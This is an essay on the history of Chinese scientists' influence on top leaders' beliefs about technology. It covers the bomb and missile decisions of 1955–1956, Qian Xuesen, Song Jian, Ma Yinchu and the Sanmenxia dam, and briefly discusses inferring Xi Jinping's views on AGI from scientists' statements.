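# How Chinese Scientists Have Shaped Top Leaders' Beliefs About Technology

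## How to tell whether a scientist changed a leader's mind

Scientists have advised China's leaders on technology since the 1950s, when the country decided to build nuclear weapons and missiles. Historians credit some of them with changing the leaders' beliefs. Others gave warnings that the leaders dismissed, and some gave reasons for what the leaders already wanted to do. The top leaders are the paramount leader and the few people who decide with him, in most periods the Standing Committee of the Politburo (the Communist Party's inner circle) and the senior vice-premiers.

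This history is useful today because many people outside China want to know what Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary since 2012, expects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Xi rarely talks about AI at length in public, so analysts study what China's scientists say instead. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that leading scientists' comments offer clues to policy because not all policy comes from Xi. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns against building superhuman AI, quoted Chinese scientists for a similar purpose in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

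Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, observes that academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies and often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers. But he also dates the scientists' public worries to around 2020, and thinks it was unclear at first whether those worries reached government deliberations. The scientists also disagree with each other. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Wen Gao, who had lectured the Politburo on AI, described AGI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, wanted research to shift urgently toward safety. An analyst who infers Xi's views from Yao's will therefore reach a different conclusion from one who infers them from Gao's.

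### Three ways to end up agreeing

When a leader and a scientist hold the same view, one explanation is transmission, meaning that the leader came to believe it because the scientist told him. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh makes a claim of this kind in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), arguing that the missile scientist Song Jian persuaded China's leaders in 1978–1980 that limiting nearly every couple to one child was the only way out of the country's population problem.

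Another is selection, in which a leader promotes or listens to scientists who already share his belief. Ning Wang (2011) argues in *The Making of an Intellectual Hero* that the state gave the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen many titles between 1991 and 2001 mainly because he was politically loyal and the Party wanted a model for other intellectuals.

In justification, a scientist supplies evidence for a decision that leaders have already made. If the leaders had settled on one child per couple before they saw Song's projections, and then used the projections to defend the choice, Greenhalgh's example of transmission would be an example of justification, even though it involved the same people and charts.

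Real cases mix selection and transmission. A leader who badly wants missiles may pick an adviser who thinks missiles are feasible (selection) and then learn from him what kind to build first (transmission). Most advice also needs a sponsor, a senior official or scientist who takes the argument to the top leaders and vouches for it, and the sponsor has his own reasons for passing on some arguments and withholding others. Even the most direct channel involves some selection. In a Politburo study session, an invited expert lectures the Politburo and then the general secretary speaks. ChinaTalk explains that these two-hour meetings cover topics the general secretary has deemed a priority. An invitation to lecture is therefore much stronger evidence that he already cared about the subject than that the lecture changed his mind.

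### Four tests

The easiest thing to check is whether the advice came before the leader's commitment. Advice that came afterward did not produce the commitment. Earlier advice may not have produced it either, because leaders often commit themselves privately before anyone writes a formal document, and they also commission advice once they know what they want to hear.

The content of a decision is usually better evidence. If it includes details that only the scientist could have supplied, such as an engine type or a sequence of projects, then information passed from him to the people who drafted it. Shared slogans are weaker evidence. Sheehan gives an example from AI. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain always under human control, and in October 2023 Xi issued a Global AI Governance Initiative that used nearly the same words. The experts'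 language probably reached top leaders, but their meaning may not have. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, notes in DigiChina's *Forum* on a speech Xi gave in July 2026 that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology.

It also matters whether the leader heard rival experts. A leader who listened to both sides of a technical dispute and moved toward one of them has plausibly learned something. If he heard only one side, the interpretation depends on who excluded the other. If he excluded those experts himself because he disliked their conclusions, he was choosing advice that fit what he already believed. If a sponsor excluded them and the leader had no view of his own, the one adviser he heard may have had enormous influence because nobody was there to disagree.

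The last test is whether the belief outlasted the adviser or contrary evidence. If a leader drops a view as soon as his adviser dies or loses favour, he was probably deferring to that person. If he keeps it after the adviser has gone, it looks more like his own. But if he keeps it even after the evidence offered for it has collapsed, he may never have based it on that evidence, which suggests he used the evidence to justify a view he already held. Historians also have to distinguish a lasting belief from a lasting policy. The one-child policy continued, with exemptions, until the start of 2016, but the ministries and careers built around a policy can sustain it for decades, whatever top leaders still believe.

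### A belief is not a policy

Leaders adopt policies without believing the official reasons for them, and they hold beliefs that they never act on. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Sheehan points out that the declaration put no new requirements on its signatories and that Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making, so China's leaders had reason to sign whether or not they shared the concerns in the text. Conversely, a leader could think AI is dangerous and still push its development as hard as possible because he thinks falling behind the United States is more dangerous.

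Leaders also make policy collectively. Greenhalgh describes the turn to "scientific decision-making" on population as having broken a political logjam. This suggests that even in her account, the science gave divided leaders something they could all agree to cite, whether or not it also changed anyone's mind.

A leader's words are closer to his beliefs than a policy is, but he also chooses them for their effect. In DigiChina's *Forum* on an earlier Politburo meeting about AI, Paul Triolo, another analyst of Chinese technology policy, says that experts use study sessions to inform the leaders and that Xi also uses them to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. Outsiders see only summaries of what Xi says at these sessions. Statements in the Party press are even harder to attribute to one person. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence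 explosion" could threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some readers may take this as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

### The leaders and the two scientists

Five leaders come up repeatedly. Mao Zedong led China from 1949 until he died in 1976. Zhou Enlai, his premier for nearly all of that time, dealt with the scientists far more often than Mao. Chen Yun was the Party's veteran economic planner, influential in the 1950s and again after Mao's death. Deng Xiaoping became paramount leader at the end of 1978, though he never held the top formal post. Xi Jinping is the current leader.

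Qian Xuesen (1911–2009), known in America as Tsien Hsue-shen, studied engineering in Shanghai and went to the United States in 1935. He earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and joined a group of rocket experimenters nicknamed the Suicide Squad. According to Caltech Library's *Death of JPL co founder*, he helped von Kármán and Frank Malina found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for the US Army, and followed the Allied armies into Europe to study German missiles. By 1949 he ran Caltech's jet propulsion centre.

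In 1950 the American government revoked Qian's security clearance, alleging Communist associations. When he packed eight crates for a trip to China, federal agents seized them and arrested him, but a search of his papers found nothing classified. Officials then began to deport him but also forbade him to leave, saying he knew too much. He spent five years under surveillance and partial house arrest. During that time he worked on cybernetics, the study of how feedback steers systems, which engineers first used for guns and missiles, and he published *Engineering Cybernetics* in 1954. The Los Angeles Times' *Qian Xuesen dies at 98* describes his release in 1955 as an apparent exchange for eleven American airmen captured in the Korean War.

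Song Jian describes the Chinese side of the story in unusual detail in a long tribute to Qian for Science and Technology Daily (2015). Qian reached Beijing on 28 October 1955, and by late December he was proposing missiles to two of China's marshals. A year after his return, he headed the country's new missile academy. He joined the Party in 1959, and Zhou ordered his protection when the Cultural Revolution threw the missile ministry into chaos. After leaving front-line research in the 1980s, Qian gave much of his attention to systems engineering, a set of methods for planning and coordinating the parts of a large project or organisation as a whole.

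Obituaries call Qian Xuesen the father of China's missile and space programmes. The New York Times went further and said he led them single-handedly, which Arms Control Wonk's *Qian Xuesen (1911-2009)* (2009) calls "grossly inaccurate". But in 1955 he did have experience that almost nobody else in China could match or check.

Song Jian, twenty years younger than Qian, owed much of his career to him. Song was born in Shandong in 1931, served in the People's Liberation Army and joined the Party in 1947. He then studied in Moscow, where he took an engineering degree in 1958 and a mathematics degree in 1960. He returned to join Qian's missile academy, and by 1963 he was chief designer of the control system for China's air-defence missiles. By Song's account, Qian came alone to see him one evening that June, and they talked face to face for the first time. Qian told him that systems engineering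 would be useful for economic planning and managing society as well as for weapons. He asked Song to help set up a cybernetics group at the Academy of Sciences and update *Engineering Cybernetics*.

Song did both, and then took the idea about managing society further than most. China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials, credits him with founding "population control theory", the subject of the dispute over the one-child policy. He rose through the missile ministry to vice-minister, took over the State Science and Technology Commission in the mid-1980s, and in 1986 became a State Councillor, a rank just below vice-premier. Qian's backing helped him rise, according to the *Science* review reprinted in UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). Song had needed a sponsor as an adviser, but his later rank allowed him to sponsor others.

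### What the record is made of

Outsiders have no minutes of the meetings at which China's leaders made these decisions, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews, selectively published letters, and official chronologies that Party institutions compile from closed archives. Zuoyue Wang writes in *Science and the State in Modern China* (2007) that Chinese historians of science often work under political restrictions and mostly write descriptive histories of people and institutions with a nationalist theme.

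Even for someone as famous as Qian, three or four sources that agree may all derive from one. Ning Wang compared the popular Chinese biographies and found that they borrowed heavily from a single 1991 account. In 2008 he asked Qian's son about some of the stories in two of these books, and the son had never heard them from his father. Song's tribute is independent testimony about the 1963 conversation, but for other parts of the story Song cites the biographies, including one in which Wang found copying.

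Qian was also a biased source on his own life. He told Song that in 1950 he had bought his ticket and was determined to return to the new China. His American biographer Iris Chang, whom Wang cites, argued that Qian changed or invented parts of this story after he got back, noting that in 1949 he had decided to become a US citizen. The Los Angeles Times also reported that he fought deportation at first and later changed his mind.

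Sources also disagree on smaller facts. China Vitae places Song in the Academy's cybernetics office from 1960, but by Song's account, Qian asked him to help start that office in a talk three years later. China Vitae also lists a full doctorate for him in 1960, while AINS, the Serbian engineering academy that made him a foreign member, lists a candidate's degree for that year and the full doctorate in 1990. These discrepancies matter little for an account of his career but a good deal for the timing test, whose result can depend on a few weeks.

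Scientists and their protégés have a motive for these errors, because both want the scientist to have mattered. Song calls Qian's contribution irreplaceable and prints in full a 1998 letter of regret to Qian from President Clinton's science adviser, which includes a paragraph praising Song. Party historians want the leaders to have been wise, either because they saw the point before any scientist did or because they knew to listen. Scientists who stayed loyal went along with this. Song quotes Qian as regularly saying that all the achievements belonged to the Party and the collective. One account of a career can therefore present it as proof of the scientist's genius and another as proof of the leaders' foresight, but neither was written to establish who convinced whom.

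Statements that go against their author's interests deserve more weight than others. A scientist's admission that the leaders ignored him, or a Party chronology in which a leader gives way to an expert, is better evidence than another tribute. Song, the scientist who supposedly talked China's leaders into the one-child policy, makes a surprising statement of this kind near the end of his essay. He writes that politics is always stronger than science, and that science is sometimes helpless before it. He is thinking mostly of what America did to Qian, but he presents this as a rule for the whole world.

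## The decisions to build the bomb and the missile, 1955–1956

China's leaders listened to scientists before deciding to build an atomic bomb in January 1955 and missiles in the spring of 1956. Both programmes eventually worked, which gave the scientists' admirers and the Party good reasons to claim the credit afterwards, so this section follows the events in order.

### The bomb

Mao called the atomic bomb a paper tiger in 1946. He meant that people, not weapons, decide wars, and he wanted to keep his followers from fearing the bomb. The Party was still interested in it. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reports that after Mao's speech the head of the Party's secret service began recruiting Chinese scientists abroad, especially specialists in rockets and nuclear energy. *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Zuoyue Wang, 2010) adds that in the spring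 of 1949, months before the Communists founded the People's Republic, they gave the physicist Qian Sanqiang US$50,000 in cash to buy nuclear equipment in Paris. Qian Sanqiang (a different man from the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen) had trained there in the laboratories of Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie.

American threats made the matter more urgent. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Chinese commanders suspected that the Americans were firing "atomic shells", and the Academy of Sciences sent the physicist Wang Ganchang to the front with a Geiger counter. He found no extra radioactivity. But President Eisenhower threatened to use nuclear weapons in 1953 to force an end to the war, and he repeated the threat after Mao ordered the shelling of Jinmen, a Nationalist-held island off the Chinese coast, in September 1954.

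The next month Mao asked the visiting Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons. According to Shen and Xia, Khrushchev had not expected the request. He replied that China needed its money for economic development and already had Soviet nuclear protection, and he offered only a small research reactor. Mao was unconvinced. On 23 October he told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that China had just started scientific research on the bomb.

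Meanwhile, prospectors had found uranium in the provinces of Liaoning and Guangxi. On 14 January 1955 Zhou Enlai met Qian Sanqiang and the geologist Li Siguang, who was also minister of geology, to prepare a briefing. The next day Li, his deputy Liu Jie and Qian each reported to an enlarged meeting of the Party Secretariat, which Mao and almost all the other leaders attended. There were samples of Chinese uranium ore in the room. According to EBSCO's *China Explodes Its First Nuclear Bomb*, Qian outlined the technical requirements for a nuclear explosion and used a Geiger counter to show how prospectors could find the ore by its radioactivity.

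Mao then said that China had uranium, some trained people and Soviet assistance. Other business had kept the leaders from the matter, he said, but they would have had to take it up sooner or later. He said China could succeed even on its own: "As long as we have people and resources, we can create miracles!" The meeting approved a nuclear weapons programme code-named 02. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, sent Mao a formal research plan on 18 February.

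The best evidence of what the scientists told the leaders is a speech that Zhou made to the State Council, China's cabinet, on 31 January. In *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting* (1955), he admits that he and his colleagues had invited Li and Qian to explain atomic energy several times but had only learned to recognise the terms in the documents. He passes on the two men's conclusion that China could catch up, especially with enthusiastic Soviet help. He also asks a minister, Yang Xiufeng, whether he understands atomic energy, and when Yang says no, Zhou tells him to sit in on some classes.

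This is a fairly clear case of scientists passing a belief to a leader. Zhou believed that China could master atomic energy, though he could not judge the question himself, and he named the scientists who had told him so. He learned from them that the project was feasible, but the leaders already wanted a bomb and already had ideas about what one would do. In the same speech, Zhou reports Mao's reply to an ambassador who had warned that a few hydrogen bombs would nearly finish China. Mao said that, at the very worst, a bomb would blow a hole through the Earth and come out in the United States. Khrushchev, by contrast, had received a report in April 1954, based on the views of the physicist Igor Kurchatov and others, which warned that a war fought with both sides' full arsenals could soon make life on Earth impossible. If any Chinese scientist gave Mao a similar warning, it did not affect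 how he talked.

Historians attribute the decision to fear of America and to national prestige, neither of which came from a physicist. They differ on how much fear explains. The Nuclear Museum calls the decision largely a response to the American nuclear threat. Zuoyue Wang (2015), in *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War*, points out that in January 1956 Mao thought ten years of peace were possible, and argues that prestige mattered too. Mao himself said in April 1956 that China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied, which fits both accounts.

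### The missile

Zhou had Qian Xuesen tour the industrial northeast within a few weeks of his arrival in Beijing in October 1955. In Harbin, Qian discussed whether China could and should build missiles with Chen Geng, the general who ran the Military Engineering Institute. According to *China's space development history* (Erickson 2014), he also advised Peng Dehuai on short-range guided missiles and missile research. On 20 January 1956, Peng told the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, that China had to solve the problems of air-defence rockets and launching rockets from the sea, and that it would develop the rockets itself even if the Soviet Union did not help.

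Qian's written proposal came four weeks later, on 17 February. Its title, "Suggestions on Setting up Our Country's National Defense and Aviation Industry", does not mention missiles, but the proposal covered the leadership, research, design and production that both aviation and rocketry would need. Li Yili, an engineer on China's early rockets, says in *Qian Xuesen and the Founding of Chinese Space Engineering* (2010) that Qian drafted it with Zhou's encouragement and support. If Li is right, Zhou backed the proposal before it was written and probably had a good idea of what it would recommend.

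On 14 March Zhou chaired a special meeting on the proposal. Shen and Xia date the creation of the defence ministry's Aviation Industry Commission to the same day. Its head, Marshal Nie Rongzhen, would run the weapons programmes for more than a decade. Nie submitted a plan for missile research on 10 May. On 26 May the Central Military Commission met to discuss it, and Zhou decided to go ahead. He argued that China could not wait until everything was ready and should concentrate its forces on a breakthrough at one point.

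Qualified people were very scarce. Three days after that meeting, Nie and the heads of 33 agencies agreed to transfer 30 leading specialists and more than a hundred new graduates to the missile programme. Chen Geng said the programme could have any specialist from his institute. On 8 October 1956 the government founded a missile research academy with Qian as its director. It was soon named the Fifth Academy.

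Zuoyue Wang concludes that the government launched the missile programme largely because Qian Xuesen had returned to China. Nobody makes as strong a claim about the role of Li Siguang and Qian Sanqiang in the decision to build the bomb.

### Why missiles came ahead of aircraft

In the mid-1950s China was trying to build a modern air force and needed fighters and long-range bombers, so missiles were not the obvious choice. In *Promoting and Developing Research in Theoretical Physics*, He Zuoxiu recalls the argument that the country should concentrate on missiles instead, because they flew much faster than aircraft and were better for both attack and defence. The main doubt, he recalls, was that no country had yet perfected an intercontinental missile or launched a satellite, and nobody could be sure that China, with its backward industry, would master the technology quickly.

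Qian answered the doubt with an argument about materials. According to Wang, he said that missiles would be faster and easier to make than aircraft because a missile flies only once. An aircraft engine has to run for hours at a time, flight after flight, without its metal parts cracking or wearing out, while a ballistic missile's engine burns for a few minutes at most and is then destroyed. A country that could not make alloys good enough for a reliable jet engine might therefore still be able to build a rocket.

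Single use also raises costs, because a missile force has to build a new vehicle for every shot, while a bomber can return and load more bombs. The extra cost is usually not worth it for ordinary explosives, but it can be for an atomic warhead, because a country may need only a few shots. So Qian's case was much stronger in 1956 than it would have been two years earlier, before the leaders had committed themselves to the bomb.

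Guidance was harder for missiles than for aircraft. A bomber's crew can navigate and correct its own mistakes, but a ballistic missile has to measure its motion with instruments and use the errors to correct its course. Qian had covered this kind of feedback problem in his 1954 book on cybernetics, so China had a world expert in the theory, though it had very little of the electronics industry needed to build the equipment. The bomb also made accuracy less important, since a nuclear warhead can miss by a long way and still destroy a city. Erickson notes that China's first intercontinental missiles were so inaccurate that the military had to plan on hitting targets like cities rather than an enemy's weapons.

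Erickson also gives range as a reason. China originally planned to deliver its nuclear weapons with the H-6 bomber, which could not reach Moscow or Washington from any base in China. The argument is good but partly hindsight, because China had no H-6s in 1956.

Qian had argued that missiles would be easier to build than aircraft. They were still difficult, and by 1965 the missile programme drew on more than 10,000 kinds of materials, many of which Chinese industry had to learn to make. China had its own nuclear missile ten years after the decision, while its aircraft industry struggled. But this is not a fair test of Qian's argument, because the leaders gave the missile programme much more money and staff than the aircraft makers, and much more protection from the worst of Mao's political campaigns.

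### The twelve-year plan

While the military considered Qian's proposal, he was also helping to write a national science and technology plan for 1956 to 1967. Official Chinese histories present this plan as the work of a united and far-sighted leadership. Wang's study of its origins describes a process closer to bargaining, both between Mao and Zhou and between the government and the scientists.

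The idea of a national research plan came from several places. V. A. Kovda, a Soviet soil scientist who advised the Academy of Sciences, proposed one in January 1955. The Politburo considered his report in April, while Mao and Zhou were both out of town. In June China's leading scientists also asked for a long-term plan. This is perhaps surprising, since many Western scientists disliked the idea of planned research. But China's scientists had spent several years on small production problems and on political campaigns to reform their thinking, and under a plan they could at least expect serious work.

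Zhou announced the plan in January 1956, at a conference on how the Party should treat intellectuals. He told officials that most intellectuals now belonged to the working class, which in Communist China was a promise of political safety. Mao would not go that far. He scolded officials who thought they could do without intellectuals, but his reasons were practical. "We crude types won't do," he said, giving the example of supersonic aircraft, which the Party could not build without intellectuals. Wang argues that Mao and Zhou agreed at this point only because scientists had become useful, and the agreement soon broke down. In 1957 Mao began a campaign that sent many scientists to labour camps.

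About a thousand scientists suggested problems for the plan, and some 600 specialists then spent four or five months in a Beijing hotel turning the suggestions into a single document. They quarrelled over basic research. Some scientists wanted the guiding slogan to include a phrase about laying a solid foundation, but the officials in charge vetoed it as too diffuse. The officials preferred to let practical tasks determine which sciences received support. When scientists complained again, Zhou took their side and had a 56th task added, on basic theory.

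Qian did better than most. He headed the group in charge of the overall draft, and he had done similar work in 1945–1946, when he helped Theodore von Kármán write a set of forecasts for the American air force. He also wrote the sections on aircraft and missiles, and won the debate over priority in favor of missiles. Jet propulsion and rocketry became task 37 of an eventual 57. The planners also chose six projects for emergency action: the bomb, missiles, and four fields that the weapons needed (radio electronics, automation, semiconductors and computers).

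He did not get everything he wanted, because Mao's few defence priorities now included bombers as well as missiles. In November 1956 Zhou passed on a directive from Mao to slow down the defence industry in general but get started on the atomic bomb, missiles, remote control and long-range aircraft.

### How much the scientists changed

Mao already wanted nuclear weapons when the geologist Li and the physicist Qian Sanqiang brought a rock to their meeting with him. He had asked Khrushchev for help three months earlier, in October 1954. Li and Qian may have encouraged the leaders before then, since Zhou did not say when they had given their earlier explanations, but the Party's interest in nuclear scientists goes back to the 1940s.

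The scientists' role in the missile decision is less clear. Qian Xuesen advised Peng in person before Peng promised to develop rockets, though Qian's written proposal came after the promise. Mao's words fit the idea that something changed during 1956, but they are thin evidence. In January his example of modern weaponry was a supersonic aircraft, and in April he talked about having more aircraft and guns and also atomic bombs. By November he was including missiles.

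The leaders' decisions also suggest that Qian influenced them. His proposal dealt with how to organise leadership, research and production, and within eight months China had a commission and a research academy for missiles. This is only moderate evidence, since any missile programme would need such bodies. The decision to put missiles ahead of aircraft is stronger evidence. Officials who were busy creating an air force had little reason to think of it themselves, and the argument that missiles are used only once sounds like an engineer's.

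There was rival advice on both decisions. Khrushchev advised against the bomb, and he knew far more about the cost of nuclear weapons than anyone in China, but Mao dismissed his advice. On the missile, Qian had to win an argument among the planners. His opponents could argue for aircraft, but hardly any of them could check his claims about rockets. It is unclear how much of this argument Mao and Zhou heard directly.

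The leaders stayed committed through several setbacks. The Soviet advisers left in 1960, during a famine, and officials argued over whether the economy could still afford advanced weapons. Mao wanted to continue. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, said China should build them even if it took the last penny. In March 1962 the first missile that Chinese engineers had designed themselves failed in flight, and Zhou and Deng Xiaoping still supported the programme. This persistence suggests that the leaders had come to hold the belief themselves. It could also reflect momentum, because by 1961 the missile industry had fourteen factories and more than 15,000 workers. Qian never left, so nobody can say whether the leaders would have kept believing in missiles without him.

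On balance, the scientists supplied the means for the bomb and some confidence that it would work. Qian had more influence on the leaders' beliefs about technology. They already wanted to be able to strike back at a nuclear power, and he seems to have persuaded them that a missile was the way to do it. That belief had large consequences, and they probably would not have reached it so early without him. But they had wanted a man like him for years, so his influence reflects their choice of adviser as well as his power to persuade them.

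Soviet help explains much of the leaders' confidence about the bomb. Mao cited it at the January meeting, two days before Moscow publicly offered reactors and other nuclear aid. Zhou later said that the leaders had discussed the subject internally many times by then. By Zhou's account, even the scientists' optimism relied on Soviet help. Shen and Xia judge that without it, China could not have moved from peaceful atomic research to a bomb as quickly as the United States or the Soviet Union did.

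Soviet help explains much less about the choice of missiles. China asked Moscow for missile aid in August 1956, three months after Zhou had decided to go ahead, and the Soviets offered little more than training and teaching materials. Nie was "very disappointed". A report drafted after he met his specialists in October estimated that on those terms China would need seven or eight years before it could even begin missile research and production. The Soviets made a generous offer in 1957, after Mao had backed Khrushchev against his rivals in Moscow. *Meeting of the Ministry of Defense Industry with Representatives of the Chinese* (1957), a Soviet record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, shows that in September officials from the two countries were discussing Soviet help with two Chinese institutes, one for rockets and one for guidance equipment. An agreement followed in October, and China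 soon received rockets to copy and experts to explain them. This help did a lot to make Qian's advice look good, but the leaders had already taken it.

Soviet advisers shaped the twelve-year plan more directly. One of them, Boris Lazarenko, told the Academy to buy ready-made Soviet computers instead of waiting until China could make its own. A Chinese physicist who had wanted to build everything from scratch conceded that doing so would be too slow. In 1957 about 700 Soviet specialists reviewed the draft and wrote some 1,200 pages of comments. The Chinese government then used the plan as a basis for negotiating more aid.

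### Two Bombs, One Satellite

In November 1960, less than three months after the last Soviet advisers had left, China launched a missile it had copied from a Soviet model. The Dongfeng-2 failed in March 1962 when its weak engine structure gave way to vibrations. Qian flew in to direct the investigation, and a corrected version succeeded in June 1964.

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. On 27 October 1966 an improved Dongfeng-2 carried a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres, over an area where some 10,000 people lived, and the warhead exploded above its target. *Qian Xuesen and development and testing of Chinese missile nuclear weapons* (Jiang, 2025) identifies Qian as the technical head of that test. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and on 24 April 1970 it became the fifth country to launch a satellite.

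The Chinese name for the programme is "Two Bombs, One Satellite". The word for "bomb", *dan*, can also mean a missile, and *How Cold War China Built "Two Bombs, One Satellite"* (Yu and Zheng, 2015) explains that the two *dan* were originally the atomic bomb and the missile. Later usage counted the atomic and hydrogen bombs together as one *dan* and the missile as the other. Erickson, drawing on Iris Chang's biography, finds that Qian Xuesen did not play a decisive role in the nuclear part of the programme, though the phrase makes it easy to credit him with all of it. The nuclear work belonged to physicists such as Qian Sanqiang and Wang Ganchang.

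Historians in China still argue about the programme. *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields* (Jiao and Sun, 2025) reviews the dispute and concludes from it that "asymmetric" catching up matters for China's independence, a lesson that some people now apply to AGI. By 1963 officials believed that 50 of the 57 tasks in the twelve-year plan had met their 1962 goals, though they also recognised that those goals represented the technology of the 1940s.

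Qian's standing rose with the missile program. Li Jin, who worked under him, remembered that Mao and Zhou listened to him: "He got us the funding." Li was a loyal subordinate and may have exaggerated, but in 1964 Qian did get the chance to tutor Mao personally in science. His authority had also begun to spread beyond rockets well before any results justified it. During the planning of 1956 he lectured other scientists on power generation and national communications. In 1958, before any Chinese-built missile had flown, he told newspaper readers how much grain a field could produce.

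## Scientists the leaders overruled: Ma Yinchu, Huang Wanli and the sparrow campaign

Qian Xuesen and the nuclear physicists mostly told China's leaders that something the leaders wanted was possible. A history limited to such advisers would exaggerate how far scientists could change leaders' minds, because even a leader who accepted only advice that fit his plans would appear to have been persuaded by scientists. Cases in which the advice was unwelcome are a better test of scientists' influence.

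Three well-known cases of leaders overruling scientists date from 1956 to 1960. The economist Ma Yinchu called for fewer births and lost his post as president of Peking University. The engineer Huang Wanli opposed a giant dam on the Yellow River, which the government built anyway. Biologists objected to the campaign to exterminate sparrows, and Mao eventually gave way. These cases are a biased sample too, because they are remembered for seeming to prove the scientists right, and hardly anyone recalls the experts whom leaders overruled for good reasons.

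### Ma Yinchu

Ma had better political connections than most scholars of his generation. Centre Sèvres' *La route ardue du savoir* (2023) describes how Ma, a Columbia graduate, broke with the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, befriended Zhou Enlai in wartime Chongqing and met Mao. After 1949 he ran Peking University and sat on the standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

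On 5 July 1957 the *People's Daily* published Ma Yinchu's "New Population Theory". Ma wanted families to have two children and the population to stay at about 600 million. *Multiple Readings of the Ma Yinchu Affair*, a thesis on the dispute, argues that his underlying concern was investment. A poor country builds its factories from the output it does not consume. If its population grows quickly, more output goes on food and clothing, less is left for machines, and it industrialises more slowly. This argument can hold even if food never runs out, unlike that of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who thought that population would always outgrow the food supply. The difference mattered politically because Marxists despised Malthus and Mao had publicly called Malthus's argument absurd.

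In the popular version, Mao opposed birth control and silenced Ma, the one man who dared to recommend it. The South China Morning Post writes that an enraged Mao fired Ma from the university and the legislature, confined him to a small house and banned him from publishing for twenty years. In August 1979, when the Party was restoring Ma's reputation and preparing to limit couples to one child, the *Guangming Daily* ran a headline blaming the criticism of one man for 300 million extra births.

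*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) shows that Mao had favoured birth control before Ma's article appeared. In a speech on 27 February 1957, he said that fewer births would be better, complained that humanity planned its production of cloth and steel but not of people, and wondered about setting up a ministry of birth control. The published versions of the speech omitted this passage. On 9 October, three months after Ma's article, Mao proposed a ten-year birth control programme, with three years of pilot projects, three of expansion and four to extend it everywhere. This suggests that Ma had not enraged him.

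Mao changed his mind as he prepared the Great Leap Forward, the 1958 campaign to industrialise China rapidly through mass labour. Liu, Xiong and De (2015) quote him saying in January 1958 that having many people was still a good thing. By August he thought that more than a billion would be no problem. They connect the change to his belief in mobilising the masses, which made extra people look like extra workers. Many peasants also resisted the birth control campaign, and supplies were short. But *Birth Control in Mainland China*, an early study, points out that the government could have continued the campaign in the cities, where people were more receptive. It concludes that the campaign would not have stopped so completely unless top leaders had been weakly committed from the start or had changed their minds.

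So Ma, without changing his position, went from agreeing with Mao in 1957 to disagreeing with him in 1958. Party critics attacked him, but he refused to back down. Time reported him as saying he would "go to battle with bare hands and perish rather than yield". He left the university presidency in 1960. Whyte and colleagues note that the Party never labelled him a rightist, its term for an enemy of socialism, and that he was already 78. His age might explain why the university needed a new president, but not why Party critics attacked him.

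In May of the same year, Mao told the British field marshal Bernard Montgomery that China was working to control its population growth. Mao was coming back to Ma's conclusion at about the time Ma lost his job. This suggests that Ma suffered more for defying his critics in public, and for sounding like Malthus to Marxist theorists, than for wanting fewer births. The government continued to pursue birth control after his fall, setting up a birth planning commission in 1964 and beginning to enforce limits on births in the 1970s, while Mao was still alive.

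### Huang Wanli and the Sanmenxia dam

The Yellow River crosses a plateau of soft soil and carries a great deal of it away. Wu, Wang and Xia (2007), in *Delayed Sedimentation Response to Inflow and Operations at Sanmenxia Dam*, give an average of 1.57 billion tonnes of sediment a year at Sanmenxia, a gorge on the middle river, for the period 1919–1960. That is about 50 kilograms in every cubic metre of water. On the plain below, the silt settles and lifts the riverbed above the surrounding fields, and the river periodically breaks through its dikes. It did so in 52 of the 98 years between 1841 and 1938, according to Wang Peiqiong (2016), in *Decision-making Mistakes or Alienation?*

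Any Chinese government would have wanted to stop these floods. There was also an old saying that the river would run clear when a sage appeared. *An Analysis of Sanmenxia Dam's Real Risk Aversion* (Zhang Chuncheng, 2010) quotes a poem about the dam in which Guo Moruo, the president of the Academy of Sciences, announced that the sage had arrived.

The fullest account of the decision is Shang's *A Lamentation for the Yellow River* (1998), a chapter in a book opposing the later Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze. Shang's sympathies are obvious, but he gives names and dates and often cites official publications. In October 1952 Mao visited the river and said that work on it must be done well, which both supporters and opponents of a large dam claimed as an endorsement. Deng Zihui, who headed the Party's rural department, then told Mao that China should build two smaller reservoirs first and wait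 five or ten years before attempting anything larger. Mao did not like this but could not refute it, and the government postponed the dam, so he was evidently still open to argument.

The Soviet experts who arrived in January 1954 settled the matter by recommending Sanmenxia after a joint survey with Chinese engineers. They designed a reservoir with its surface 350 metres above sea level and a capacity of 36 billion cubic metres. It was meant to catch all the silt from upstream and send clear water down to the plain.

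A cubic metre of settled silt weighs very roughly 1.3 tonnes, so the river would fill about 1.2 billion cubic metres of the reservoir each year and all of it in thirty years. The designers themselves estimated 25 to 30 years. Supporters of the dam answered that terraces and trees on the plateau would keep the soil out of the river. The Chinese engineers forecast that these measures would halve the silt by 1967 and eliminate it within fifty years. Their Soviet colleagues thought this far too optimistic and forecast a reduction of 20 per cent by 1967 and 50 per cent within fifty years. The planners hoped the reservoir would last 50 to 70 years with extra dams on the tributaries to catch silt.

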